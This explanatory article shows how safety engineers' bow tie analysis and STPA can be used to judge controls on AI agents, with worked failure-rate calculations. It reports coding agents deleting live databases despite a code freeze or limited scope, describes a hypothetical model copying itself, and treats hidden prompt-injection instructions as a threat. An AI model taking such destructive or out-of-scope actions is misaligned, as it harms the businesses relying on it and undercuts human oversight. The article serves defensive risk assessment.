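# Bow tie analysis and STPA for judging whether controls on AI risks work

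## What does it mean to judge a safety control on an AI system?

Bow tie analysis and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are techniques from safety engineering, the study of how systems such as aircraft and chemical plants cause harm and how to prevent it. Analysts use both to examine controls, the measures meant to keep a dangerous system from harming people or property. A bow tie diagram shows a central event, its possible causes and consequences, and the controls along each path from cause to event and from event to consequence. In STPA, the analyst maps which people or parts of a system direct others, then asks how each command could be unsafe.

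Bow tie analysis and STPA come from outside AI research. AI risk researchers took them up in the early 2020s because AI developers, like older industries, have to decide whether their safety controls are good enough. The controls that developers have put around their models include filters, permissions, monitors and human reviewers.

### Preventive and reactive controls

A control is any technical or human measure meant to make a harmful event less likely or less damaging. *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), reproduces the definition in the international standard ISO 31000:2018, where a control is a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", such as a process, policy, device or practice. According to a note to the definition, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", so a measure can count as a control even if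 it does nothing. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for writers of AI standards, uses "risk management measure" for nearly the same thing and allows the inadequacy of a measure to count as a source of risk.

Safety engineers sort controls by whether they act before or after the top event, the moment when people lose control over something dangerous but harm has not yet followed. Preventive controls act before it to stop a cause from bringing it about, and reactive controls act after it to limit the harm.

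Preventive controls on AI systems include:

- data filtering, where a developer removes dangerous material (instructions for culturing a virus, say) before training a model;
- access limits, which restrict who can use a model or what the model itself can reach;
- approval steps, where a person has to agree before an AI system carries out a risky action.

Reactive controls include automatic alerts about unusual behaviour, the suspension of offending accounts, and incident response plans, which set out who does what when something goes wrong.

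Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, describe two cases that involve both kinds of control. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs as well as people or better across a wide variety of cognitive tasks.) In the first case, a model copies itself during or just after training. To prevent that, a company could cut the training computers off from other networks, or require several people to authorise access. If the model still copies itself, the company can use automatic searches for copies and an incident response plan. In the second, more ordinary case, users get around the limits on how many requests they may send to a model. The company can use authentication and a cap on the number of devices per access key to prevent this, and can respond to it with alerts about abnormal usage, human review and account suspension.

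Whether a control counts as preventive depends on which event the analyst puts at the center of the bow tie. Suspending an account responds to a bypassed limit, but it also prevents whatever that user would have tried next. In the self-copying case, Koessler and Schuett put physical access controls on both sides of the event. Insurance is not a control under the definition used here, because it makes a loss easier for the policyholder to bear without making the event less likely or less damaging.

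### Existing, working, sufficing

When a company says its AI system has safeguards, it may mean that a given control exists, that the control works when needed, or that all the controls together are sufficient. People easily confuse these claims, because saying that a control exists sounds like saying that it works and that the controls are sufficient.

Whether a control exists is the easiest thing to establish, since an inspector can read a policy or look at a settings page, but it is also the least informative. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's own posts that the agent wiped a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was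 intended to prevent any change to live systems. An inspector could have recorded that a freeze was in place, but whatever the freeze consisted of, the agent could still write to the database.

Approval steps can fail less visibly. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, long asked users by default to approve each command before it ran. People who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Its August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the prompts.

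That number alone does not show that the approval step fails. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic concedes, and an attentive reviewer would approve those too. A better test is how many of the dangerous commands people stop, but this is much harder to measure because dangerous commands are rare and someone has to plant them. Anthropic did compare the two methods and found that automated screening matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. However, it published the result in the announcement that made automated screening the default, so it had a reason to want this result.

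A control can also exist and work as designed while the system as a whole remains too weakly protected. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, together with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents. Jer Crane of PocketOS blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* lists the faults he found. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. The cloud provider, Railway, let a single call erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. Access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another.

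PocketOS had backups that might well have worked after a corrupted table or a botched update, but they were useless against a command that erased the whole volume. TechRound reports that Railway kept separate disaster backups and restored the database in about 30 minutes once its engineers began work. The OECD entry's description of the loss as "all backups" is therefore too strong. PocketOS's own controls were not enough, and recovery depended on a control that belonged to Railway.

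All three questions appear in the standard literature. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a body that writes technical standards, publishes a guide to risk assessment techniques under the number IEC 31010:2019. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) is a national edition with identical technical content, and its clause on existing controls tells the assessor to check:

- whether the controls are in place, can operate as intended and achieve the expected results;
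- whether their design has shortcomings and whether there are gaps between them;
- whether they function independently or only collectively;
- whether anything could weaken them, including common-cause failures, in which several controls fail for one shared reason;
- whether the controls bring in new risks of their own.

Under the same clause, assessors should use evidence where possible to validate their assumptions about how well a control works, above all for the controls they expect to reduce risk the most.

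Unlike the other two questions, sufficiency has to be judged against a threshold. Controls are sufficient if people are prepared to accept the risk that remains, and testing cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and Schuett leave open how AI companies should set the level of risk they will take. Gipiškis and colleagues think that judging acceptability is arguably the hardest step in the whole process for general-purpose AI, because it mixes technical and moral judgement. An engineer in a mature industry may be able to look up a threshold in an approved standard, but no such threshold exists for frontier AI. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that a developer's safety team or management should not set one alone.

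### How the two techniques reached AI

Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett published their review in July 2023 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They note that one earlier writer had drawn a bow tie diagram in 2022 for the deployment of a harmful AI system, and that others had argued that STPA suits AI better than the traditional methods do. Koessler and Schuett added a search across many techniques and gave reasons for keeping some and dropping others.

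They started from IEC 31010:2019 and then looked at four industries with a long tradition of risk assessment: finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They read guidelines and textbooks and consulted risk managers. They found more than 100 techniques, though most of the popular ones were already in the standard.

Koessler and Schuett shortened the list by excluding four kinds of technique: those that apply only to business risks and not to harm to society, those that neglect rare but extreme events, those meant to help people perform routine tasks reliably, and those developed for hardware failure. They thought hardware failure was much less critical for catastrophic risks from AI.

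Of the remaining techniques, they prioritized those that can handle complex interactions between events, that combine the views of people with different knowledge, and that give insight into future developments. They preferred qualitative techniques because the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe is so hard to estimate, but they kept a few quantitative ones. Where several techniques were similar, they picked one to represent the group.

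Ten survived. Koessler and Schuett rated each as "strongly recommended", "recommended" or "encouraged", in descending order.

| Technique | What it is for | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Developing possible futures and looking for the risks in them | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Tracing a risk back to its causes by asking "why?" repeatedly | Recommended |
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sorting known risks into categories and finding gaps | Strongly recommended |
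| Causal mapping | Drawing how causes and consequences affect one another | Recommended |
| Delphi technique | Collecting expert forecasts over several anonymous rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Estimating how one event changes the likelihood of others | Encouraged |
| Bow tie analysis | Mapping the controls before and after an undesired event | Recommended |
| STPA | Working back from undesired events to how controls could fail | Encouraged |
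| Checklists | Spreading routine risk decisions across an organisation | Encouraged |
| Risk matrices | Ranking risks by consequence and by likelihood or vulnerability | Strongly recommended |

Bow tie analysis and STPA are the only techniques that Koessler and Schuett included partly for their focus on controls. They also included the bow tie for its simplicity and STPA for its comprehensive view of the whole system. STPA's lower rating is consistent with how long it takes to learn and apply, which is why they advise companies to begin with the bow tie.

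The contents list of IEC's *Risk management* (2019), the original of the standard, includes bow tie analysis but not STPA. It groups the bow tie with two other techniques for analysing controls: hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), which food producers use to monitor the points where contamination can enter, and layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how far a set of independent safeguards reduces a risk. Koessler and Schuett kept the bow tie and dropped HACCP and LOPA as possibly too simple for catastrophic AI risks. They added STPA because it can deal with complex interactions, which the bow tie handles badly, as they acknowledge. There is some sense in having both a simple technique and a thorough one.

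Koessler and Schuett shortlisted these techniques by reasoning about them, without trying them out at an AI company, and they describe their own suggestions as fairly general. They say the techniques will not be enough for catastrophic risks, and that developers also need to test for dangerous capabilities. Although they had catastrophes in mind, they note that the techniques can also be used for lesser risks, and a wiped database is one of those.

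Some of the reasons Koessler and Schuett gave in 2023 for excluding techniques hold less well now. They left out the techniques for human reliability because they saw no routine task at AI companies that could end in catastrophe if an employee did it badly, but said these would deserve another look if employees came to oversee dangerous AI systems. An engineer who approves an agent's commands all day is doing a routine task of roughly that kind, though usually only a company's data is at stake. They also said the hardware techniques would be worth reconsidering if one AI system were ever used to keep another in check.

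### An invented system

Both techniques are easier to follow with a concrete example. The company and AI system here are invented, but the real incidents above came from similar systems.

The company keeps its customer records in a database. An AI agent works on that database and has write access to it, which means that the agent can add, change and delete records as well as read them. Four other parts surround the agent:

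- An engineer assigns the agent its tasks. The engineer must also approve any destructive command, such as one that deletes records, before the agent may run it.
- An automatic filter screens what the agent reads, looking for text that could mislead it, such as instructions that an outsider has hidden in a customer's message.
- A backup program copies the database every hour.
- A security team can revoke the agent's credentials, the digital keys with which it logs in to the database.

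## How is a bow tie diagram built?

A bow tie diagram has the causes in a column on the left, the top event in the middle and the consequences in a column on the right. Lines join them, giving the diagram its bow tie shape, and the controls are drawn on these lines. In a bow tie for the invented company, the agent's destructive command would be in the middle, the engineer's approval to the left of it and the backups to the right.

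### Where the technique came from

Pilkington's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* traces the bow tie to two older techniques. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Event tree analysis starts from an event and works forward, branching at each safety measure according to whether it succeeds or fails. Joining a fault tree to an event tree at the event they share gives the outline of a bow tie.

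A bow tie leaves out much of what the fault tree and event tree contain. The standard guide is *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), published by two industry bodies, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute (EI). It explains that a fault tree links failures with AND and OR, while a bow tie keeps this logic but does not show it. Any one of the threats can cause the top event (OR), but a threat gets past a barrier only if the threat occurs and the barrier fails (AND). A bow tie also omits the branches on which a barrier succeeds and the accident stops. Analysts often use the two trees to calculate probabilities, but they draw a bow tie mainly to show people who are not risk specialists what protects them.

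Nobody knows for certain who drew the first bow tie diagram. Most histories point to the 1979 notes for a course on hazard analysis at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British chemical company, and CCPS and EI connect these notes with a lecture at the University of Queensland in Australia. But according to *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), David Gill of ICI wrote the paper on bow ties in those notes, and staff at the university received the notes only in 2007. A colleague recalled, some forty years after the event, that Gill had presented the technique as early as 1975. Another account credits Derek Viner, who taught at a college in Ballarat, Australia, and drew a similar diagram for his students in 1979.

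The bow tie became widespread only after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, an explosion and fire on a North Sea oil platform. Lord Cullen, who reported on the disaster, concluded that companies understood far too little about the hazards of their own operations. Shell was the first major company to make bow ties part of its normal business, and many others had followed by the end of the 1990s. It is less clear how Shell came to the technique. Pilkington credits Shell-funded research at the universities of Leiden and Manchester in the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to IChemE's history, Gill and a colleague taught a course to Shell staff in the Netherlands in 1991, and the participants had not seen a bow tie before. Both accounts could be true, and IChemE suggests only that the course may have started Shell's interest. Airports, airlines and military aviation organisations now use bow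 ties too, according to *The origins and evolution of the BowTie methodology*, a page from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA.

For a long time companies drew bow ties by their own in-house rules. Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* that the results ranged from "excellent to abysmal". They were on the committee behind the 2018 guide, which was meant to give everyone the same rules.

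### The eight elements

A company needs a list of hazards before it starts a bow tie analysis, because the method does not discover them. A team then usually builds the diagram in a workshop, often with sticky notes on a large sheet of paper. *Lessons Learned from Real World Application of the Bow-tie Method* (Lewis and Smith, 2010) gives a plain question for each step, such as "How can control be lost?" for the threats and "How might controls fail?" for the degradation factors.

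The team begins with the hazard, the activity or thing that can do harm. (In STPA, "hazard" means a dangerous state of the system.) CGE Risk Management Solutions' *Bowtie Methodology Manual* (2015) uses the example of a lion in a zoo. The zoo needs its animals, and the lion harms nobody as long as it stays in its cage. Most hazards are likewise part of normal business, since a company would get rid of any it did not need. A good entry is specific about scale and place. Manton and colleagues would reject "LPG" (liquefied petroleum gas) but accept "storing 50 tons of LPG in a bullet" (a type of pressurised tank). A common mistake is to enter the harm, such as an explosion, as the hazard.

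The next element is the top event, which in the zoo example is the lion getting out. Manton and colleagues call this the "oh no" moment. If the keepers catch the lion in time, the zoo has had a close call. The entry should describe what control people have lost, and how. *Driving quality and consistency in barrier management* (Boult, Rowe and McCulloch, 2020) gives three examples of what is not a top event: corrosion of a tank is a threat, an explosion is a consequence, and a failed high-level alarm is a barrier failure. The wording can take several attempts. Wolters Kluwer's *The bowtie method* recommends starting with a generic "loss of control" and making it more specific as the diagram develops.

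Threats are the causes that would produce the top event if no barrier stopped them. Each one has to be sufficient by itself and specific enough to suggest barriers. "Bad weather" is too vague for a bow tie about driving, since ice and fog require different precautions.

It is a mistake to list a barrier's failure as a threat. Manton and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes fail while it is parked in a garage. Nobody loses control of the car, because it is not moving. The threat is driving at high speed, and the brakes are a barrier against it. If the team lists "brakes fail" as a threat, the diagram no longer shows what the brakes are for, and the team may count them twice, once as protection and once as a cause. The zoo example makes this mistake by listing a cage door left open as a threat. The door is similar to an open valve in a chemical plant, which Manton and colleagues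 treat as a failed barrier. They recommend combining the faulty condition with an activity, as in "starting operation with isolation valve(s) in incorrect position". In the zoo example, the threat could be that a keeper moves the lion into a cage with an open door.

Consequences are the harmful outcomes the top event can lead to. Boult and colleagues recommend naming both the damage and the event behind it, as in "environmental damage due to liquid spill". The team should describe the worst credible outcome, assuming that no reactive barrier works. Listing minor injuries, major injuries and deaths separately is too detailed, because it adds branches that are likely to have the same barriers. Manton and colleagues advise teams to settle the consequences before the threats, because people define the threats better once they know how large an event they are dealing with.

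The team then adds the preventive barriers between the threats and the top event, in the order in which they act. A barrier may be a device, software or something a person does, but it must be able to stop the threat completely. Part of a barrier therefore does not count as one. An emergency shutdown valve does nothing until something detects the rising pressure and something or someone decides to close the valve, so the barrier is the detector, the decision and the valve together. Training, competence and procedures do not count either, because they may help a person to stop an accident but do not stop one themselves. The zoo's manual lists "competent zoo keepers" as a barrier, which the 2018 rules would not allow.

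Teams that ignore these rules end up with too many barriers. In *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a conference paper named after the guide, Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) show a drilling contractor's bow tie with 20 supposed barriers on the left and 32 on the right. They worry that managers who see so many will believe an accident cannot happen. When a team applies the rules, one to five barriers usually remain on each threat's line.

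Reactive barriers go between the top event and the consequences. The zoo has escape alarms, a search plan and a dart gun. The standard is lower on this side because a reactive barrier only has to reduce the harm, not prevent it. Manton and colleagues mention a water curtain against escaping ammonia that might work for only half of the possible wind directions and reduce the impact by 70%. A barrier can appear on several lines, but Boult and colleagues allow it on only one side of the top event. Koessler and Schuett break this rule in their example of a self-copying model, which has physical access controls on both sides. To follow it, they would have to say which access control keeps the model from copying itself and which one limits what a copy can do.

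The last two elements concern the barriers themselves. A degradation factor is a condition that makes a barrier fail or weaken. The zoo's cage has a self-closing gate that runs on mains electricity, so a power cut is a degradation factor for the gate. The description should be more specific than "the barrier fails", because different causes of failure need different solutions. For example, an alarm that an operator has to answer can fail because the alarm is broken or because the operator does not know what to do. Older texts use the term "escalation factor", because the risk escalates when a barrier fails.

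A degradation control keeps a degradation factor from disabling a barrier. Training and maintenance are degradation controls, so they belong on a side line leading to the barrier they support. Teams often draw them on the main line by mistake, as if they could stop the accident directly. The December 2005 fire at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, shows why they still matter. A tank overflowed there because workers had not correctly returned its overfill switch to service after maintenance a few months earlier. The switch was a barrier, the faulty maintenance was a degradation factor, and testing the switch after maintenance would have been a degradation control. Manton and colleagues consider attention to how barriers degrade the most important difference between bow ties and similar techniques.

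### Why the choice of top event matters

Whether a control is preventive or reactive depends on the top event, so an analyst who redefines the event can move a control to the other side of the diagram without changing the control itself.

An output filter, a program that checks a chatbot's answers and withholds dangerous ones before the user sees them, can be preventive or reactive depending on the top event. Suppose the developer wants to keep people from culturing a dangerous virus with the chatbot's help. If the top event is "the model writes instructions for culturing the virus", the filter is reactive because it acts after that event. The preventive barriers are whatever keeps the model from writing the instructions, such as its refusal to answer. If the top event is instead "a user receives the instructions", the filter acts before it and is preventive. The threat is then that the model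 writes the instructions, since this would be enough to cause the top event if there were no filter.

A filter that removes only the most dangerous lines from an answer could count as a reactive barrier, since it reduces the harm, but not as a preventive barrier against the user receiving the instructions, because some of them would still reach the user.

The choice of top event also affects how well protected the system looks. With the earlier event, the right-hand side has a filter, and the developer can add account suspension after it, so the diagram looks balanced. The right-hand side is nearly empty with the later event, because the developer can suspend the user's account or alert the authorities but cannot take the instructions back. Both diagrams contain the same controls, but only the second makes it obvious how little the developer can do once the text is out. A company's count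 of its preventive controls therefore means little unless the company also names the top event.

The drawing rules do not determine which of these two events should be the top event, but they do exclude some others. CGE Risk Management Solutions want the organisation to be able to regain control after the top event, so "a user has cultured the virus" would come too late for a chatbot developer. There is a case for choosing the later of the two events, because text that nobody outside the company has seen is arguably still under the company's control.

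### The bow tie of the example system

For the invented company, the hazard is an AI agent with write access to the live customer database. The top event is "the agent issues a destructive command that the database executes". A command that the engineer refuses to approve does not cause the top event, because the database never executes it. The wording also covers deletions that the engineer wanted, but the diagram is only about unwanted ones.

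There are three threats: an ambiguous instruction, malicious text in a document that the agent reads, and credentials that are too broad. The last of these is not yet a proper threat. Like the open valve, a broad credential does nothing until someone uses it, so the entry needs an activity as well. This is the left-hand side of the diagram:

| Threat | Preventive barriers, in order |
|---|---|
| The engineer asks the agent to "clear out old customers", and the agent includes some who are still active | The engineer refuses to approve the command |
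| An outsider hides an instruction to delete records in a customer's message, and the agent reads it | The filter blocks the message; the engineer refuses to approve the command |
| While working on a test copy of the database, the agent uses a credential that also opens the live one | The engineer refuses to approve the command |

And this is the right-hand side:

| Consequence | Reactive barriers, in order |
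|---|---|
| The company loses customer records for good because of the deletion | Staff notice the loss and restore the latest hourly backup |
| The agent damages further records because it goes on issuing commands | The security team revokes the agent's credentials; staff restore the latest backup from before the damage |

The barrier in the first row is the restoration, not the backup program, because a copy helps only if someone restores it. The company can still lose up to an hour of changes after restoring the copy, which is acceptable for a reactive barrier.

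Approval fatigue from too many requests is a degradation factor for the engineer's approval. A suitable degradation control would be to hand routine deletions to a fixed script that someone has checked, so that only unusual commands need approval. This would help the engineer notice a bad command but would not stop one, so it does not go on the main line. Dropping the approval step for work on the test copy would be riskier, because the engineer's approval is the only barrier against the third threat, a command that seems to concern the test copy but reaches the live data.

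The engineer's approval is on all three lines, and it is the only barrier on two of them. The company could easily miss this if it only had a list of its four controls. In the case of the ambiguous instruction, the person who checks the command also wrote the instruction, and may misread the command for the same reason they miswrote the instruction. Boult and colleagues require a barrier to be independent of the threat, and this one is only partly independent. The diagram's lines do not show that the same person appears in both places, so the team has to notice it. Lewis and Smith concede that there are better ways than a bow tie to model complex relationships between controls.

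### A real deletion on the same diagram

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 followed the path of the third threat. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. When Jer Crane of PocketOS questioned it, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

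The cloud provider, Railway, published its own version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab explains there that the agent found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for the entire account. Railway also offered tokens for single projects, but Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Crane and Railway each had a reason to blame the other, but they agree that the token was too broad and that the deletion went through at once, which makes these main points somewhat more credible.

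A bow tie for PocketOS would show no working barrier between this threat and the top event. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older programming interface that the agent used did not. The right-hand side would show the restoration from Railway's disaster backups, which limited the harm. Such accidents have continued. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported in October 2026 that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

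Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older interface. The delay's place on the bow tie depends on what "executes" means in the top event. If a command executes when the database accepts it, the delay is reactive, because the customer can still undo the deletion. If the command executes only when the database erases the data, the delay is preventive. The invented company would have to choose between these meanings before adding such a delay to its own diagram. The first fits better, because once the system has accepted an agent's unwanted deletion, the agent is already out of control, even if the data is still there.

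## How can one tell whether a barrier is strong enough?

The bow tie of the example system shows where the filter, the engineer's approval and the backups act, but not how often they work. CCPS and EI want every barrier on a bow tie to be "effective, independent and auditable", which keeps weak and duplicate entries off the diagram. A barrier that meets these criteria can still fail fairly often. The analyst also needs its probability of failure on demand, which is the fraction of the times the company needs the barrier that it fails to work.

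### The criteria, applied to three controls

*Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (Slater and Hill, 2024) repeats the industry's wording that an effective barrier has to be "big enough", "strong enough" and "fast enough". A bund, the wall around a fuel tank, has to hold everything that could leak out. A relief valve has to open before the vessel bursts.

A barrier is independent if it does not rely on any other barrier on its line and the accident it should contain does not disable it. The bunds at Buncefield failed the second condition, because the burning fuel melted the sealant in their joints and ran out. Barriers can also share a part without anyone noticing. Rowe and Shaw, in *Are You as Safe as You Think You Are?*, give the example of two types of flame detector that report to one control panel. These count as a single barrier, since both are useless if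 the panel fails. When Rowe and Shaw merged such entries on real bow ties, several threat lines shrank from more than ten barriers to two or three. Some experienced engineers and managers told them that the merged diagrams made them less sure of their plant's safety.

Auditable means that someone can check whether the barrier works. For an active barrier, this involves checking three parts, because it has to detect a problem, decide what to do and act. A passive barrier such as a bund does its job just by standing there. All the barriers in the example system are active:

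| Barrier | Detect | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | Software recognises a command as destructive and holds it | The engineer judges whether the company wants it | The database runs the command only if the engineer approves |
| Filter | Software finds text that looks like a hidden instruction | It compares its suspicion score with a threshold | It withholds the message from the agent |
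| Restoring a backup | Staff notice that records are missing | They choose a copy from before the deletion | They restore the copy and check it |

The engineer can stop a destructive command only if the software recognises it as destructive and asks for approval. A command that overwrites every address with a blank does as much damage as a deletion, but a list of forbidden words may not include it. The approval step also does nothing if the agent can reach the database another way, for example with a credential that bypasses the approval software. Rowe and Shaw call capacity, current condition and the use of overrides "gatekeepers", meaning that if a barrier scores zero on any of them, its other qualities do not matter. To audit the approval step, the company could plant harmless commands that look dangerous and count how many the engineer stops.

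The filter is fast enough if it finishes before the agent reads the message. The company can audit it with planted messages too.

Independence is the main difficulty with the backups. At PocketOS, the agent's credentials gave it access to the place where the copies were stored, which must not be possible. A log showing that the backup program ran every hour is weak evidence, because it covers none of the three parts in the table. A drill in which staff restore the database from a copy tests the decision and the action, but not whether staff would notice the loss.

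A probability of failure is more useful than a score for a barrier because it refers to something that people can count. Rowe and Shaw calculate a score by adding ratings of a barrier's strength and readiness, then dividing by its criticality, which is higher the more often the threat occurs and the more the plant relies on that barrier. A relief valve gets 15 points and a corrosion-resistant containment system gets 9.2. Higher scores are supposed to be better, but Rowe and Shaw describe the 9.2 as considerably better than the 15. The containment system probably is the better barrier, but it scores lower because corrosion is always present, which raises its criticality. According to CCPS and EI, some companies tried numerical scores and moved away from them, partly because scoring took a lot of time and people could game it. CCPS and EI recommend simple colours for a barrier's condition.

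### From failure rates to losses

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, write out the calculation for a bow tie. For one threat, it is:

top events per year = threats per year × probability that barrier 1 fails × probability that barrier 2 fails, and so on for each further preventive barrier

Suppose outsiders' hidden instructions would lead to 100 dangerous commands a year at the invented company if nothing stopped them. If the filter and the engineer's approval each fail one time in ten, the company can expect 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 top event a year. If restoring a backup fails one time in twenty, the company can expect 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 unrecovered losses a year, or one every twenty years.

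These figures are averages. If top events happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%, and the chance of at least one unrecovered loss is about 5%.

The total number of top events a year is the sum of those caused by each threat. Suppose the engineer also gives the agent ten ambiguous instructions a year that would each lead to an unwanted deletion if nothing stopped them. The approval step is the only barrier against them and fails one time in ten, so they cause 10 × 0.1 = 1 top event a year. Ambiguous instructions are ten times rarer than hidden instructions but cause as many top events. A company that looked only at how often each threat occurs would spend its money on the filter, which doesn't stop ambiguous instructions.

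The multiplication is correct only if the barriers fail independently. Hartsell and colleagues state that they assume no two barriers share a way of failing, and that whether one works does not depend on whether another did. In the example, the engineer's failure rate has to be the rate for commands that result from messages the filter missed. These commands are likely to be harder to spot than average, since the filter has already removed the clumsy attempts. If the company tests the engineer on a mixture of clumsy and subtle cases, it may measure one failure in ten and get a much higher rate in practice.

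### When barriers fail together

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model to allow for common-cause failure. Beta is the share of a barrier's failures that have a cause which disables the other barriers as well. The remaining failures are independent. If two barriers each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is:

((1 − beta) × p)² + beta × p

The squared term covers cases in which both barriers fail for separate reasons. The other term covers the shared cause, which counts only once because it makes both barriers fail together.

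This example assumes beta = 0.3 for the filter and the approval step. Each barrier still fails with probability 0.1, but the probability that both fail rises to (0.7 × 0.1)² + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0049 + 0.03 = 0.0349. The company can now expect about 3.5 top events a year from hidden instructions instead of 1. Expected unrecovered losses rise from 0.05 to 0.17 a year, or about one every six years.

The shared cause accounts for 0.03 of the 0.0349, so improvements that leave it in place achieve less than one would expect:

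| Preventive barriers | Top events a year if failures are independent | Top events a year if beta = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each failing 1 time in 10 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Three, each failing 1 time in 10 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Two, each failing 1 time in 20 | 0.25 | 1.6 |

Adding a third barrier hardly helps if the shared cause disables that one too. Keeping the original two barriers and lowering beta from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the number of top events to 1.8. This is nearly as good as halving the failure rate of both barriers, and it may be cheaper.

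A filter and a human reviewer can fail from the same cause, even though they seem very different. Suppose the approval screen shows the engineer the agent's own summary of what a command will do. If a well-disguised message gets past the filter and misleads the agent, the summary may be wrong too, and the engineer then approves the command because of it. The company could reduce this dependence by showing the engineer the command itself and a count, taken from the database, of the records it would delete. A more ordinary shared cause is a deadline, if somebody loosens the filter to save time and the engineer also hurries through the approvals.

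Preventive and reactive barriers can also fail from the same cause. The figure of 0.17 losses still depends on the restoration failing independently of everything before it. If one in ten of the destructive commands also erased the backups, as the command at PocketOS did, the restoration would fail in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5% of cases. The company would then permanently lose data about once every two years.

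A bow tie does not show any of this. The filter and the approval step appear as two boxes on a line whether beta is 0 or 1, even though the second box adds no protection at beta = 1. Slater and Hill point out another kind of dependence, where one barrier's failure puts more load on the next. If the company's filter starts to miss more messages, careful review by the engineer matters more, but the engineer also has more bad commands to review.

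Slater and Hill propose redrawing the barriers with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which records what each function in a system needs from the others, such as inputs, resources and timing. Applied to the Buncefield controls, the method shows how much depended on the operator and the highest-level alarm. If the operator ignored the lower alarms and the highest one failed to sound, nothing would detect the overflow in time. This is a fair account of the weakness, but investigators had already explained the accident, so the example does not show that an analyst would have found the problem beforehand.

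### Barriers whose strength changes

A single failure rate is an average over good and bad days. Suppose that on nine days out of ten the filter and the engineer each fail 5% of the time. On the tenth day the company is moving data between systems, the documents differ from the filter's usual input, the engineer is overloaded, and each fails 55% of the time. The average failure rate for each barrier is still 10%. Of the 100 dangerous commands a year, 90 come on ordinary days and cause 90 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.2 top events. The other ten cause 10 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 3 top events. The total of about 3.2 is close to the result with beta = 0.3. Although the barriers fail independently on any given day, they fail together more often than their average rates imply because both are weak on the same days.

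Conditional models represent such changes directly. In ReSonAte, Hartsell and colleagues replaced each barrier's fixed failure rate with one that depends on current faults, the environment, and the output of the system's monitors. They tried it on a simulated self-driving car. The top event is that the car approaches an obstruction at an unsafe speed, and the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in its path. The preventive barrier is the car's main controller, a neural network that steers by camera and should slow the car down. The reactive barrier is automatic emergency braking, which relies on radar. In their model, the braking is less likely to succeed in heavy rain and cannot succeed if the radar has failed. The main controller's chance of success depends on seven readings: whether each of the three cameras is blurred, whether each is blocked, and how much the images differ from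 a monitor's training images.

To estimate how often the controller fails to slow for another vehicle, the researchers ran 300 simulations in which this was the only threat, and varied the other conditions. They then used the model to estimate the risk of a collision throughout about 600 further simulated drives. The estimates rose and fell with the number of actual collisions and fitted the results better than a single fixed rate, even though the fixed rate had the unfair advantage of being calculated from those same collisions. The model overestimated the risk when conditions were very bad.

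Collisions were so frequent in these drives, averaging 0.83 per minute, that the failure rates were easy to estimate. Hartsell and colleagues concede that a more refined system would seldom fail under normal conditions, and that random trials would then rarely include the unusual combinations of conditions that cause accidents. A conditional model also covers only the conditions its builders thought to include. It can represent rain that affects both the cameras and the radar, but if its builders overlooked a fault in software that both barriers use, its estimate would still be too optimistic.

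For the invented company, the relevant conditions might be how many approvals the engineer has already handled that day, the type of document, and whether a data migration is in progress. Even a rough analysis of these conditions would lead to a useful rule, such as pausing the agent's write access during migrations.

### What counts as evidence of a failure rate

The most direct evidence comes from trials with planted cases. Everyday records are less useful because a filter's log lists the messages it blocked but not the ones it missed, so nobody can calculate the share that got through.

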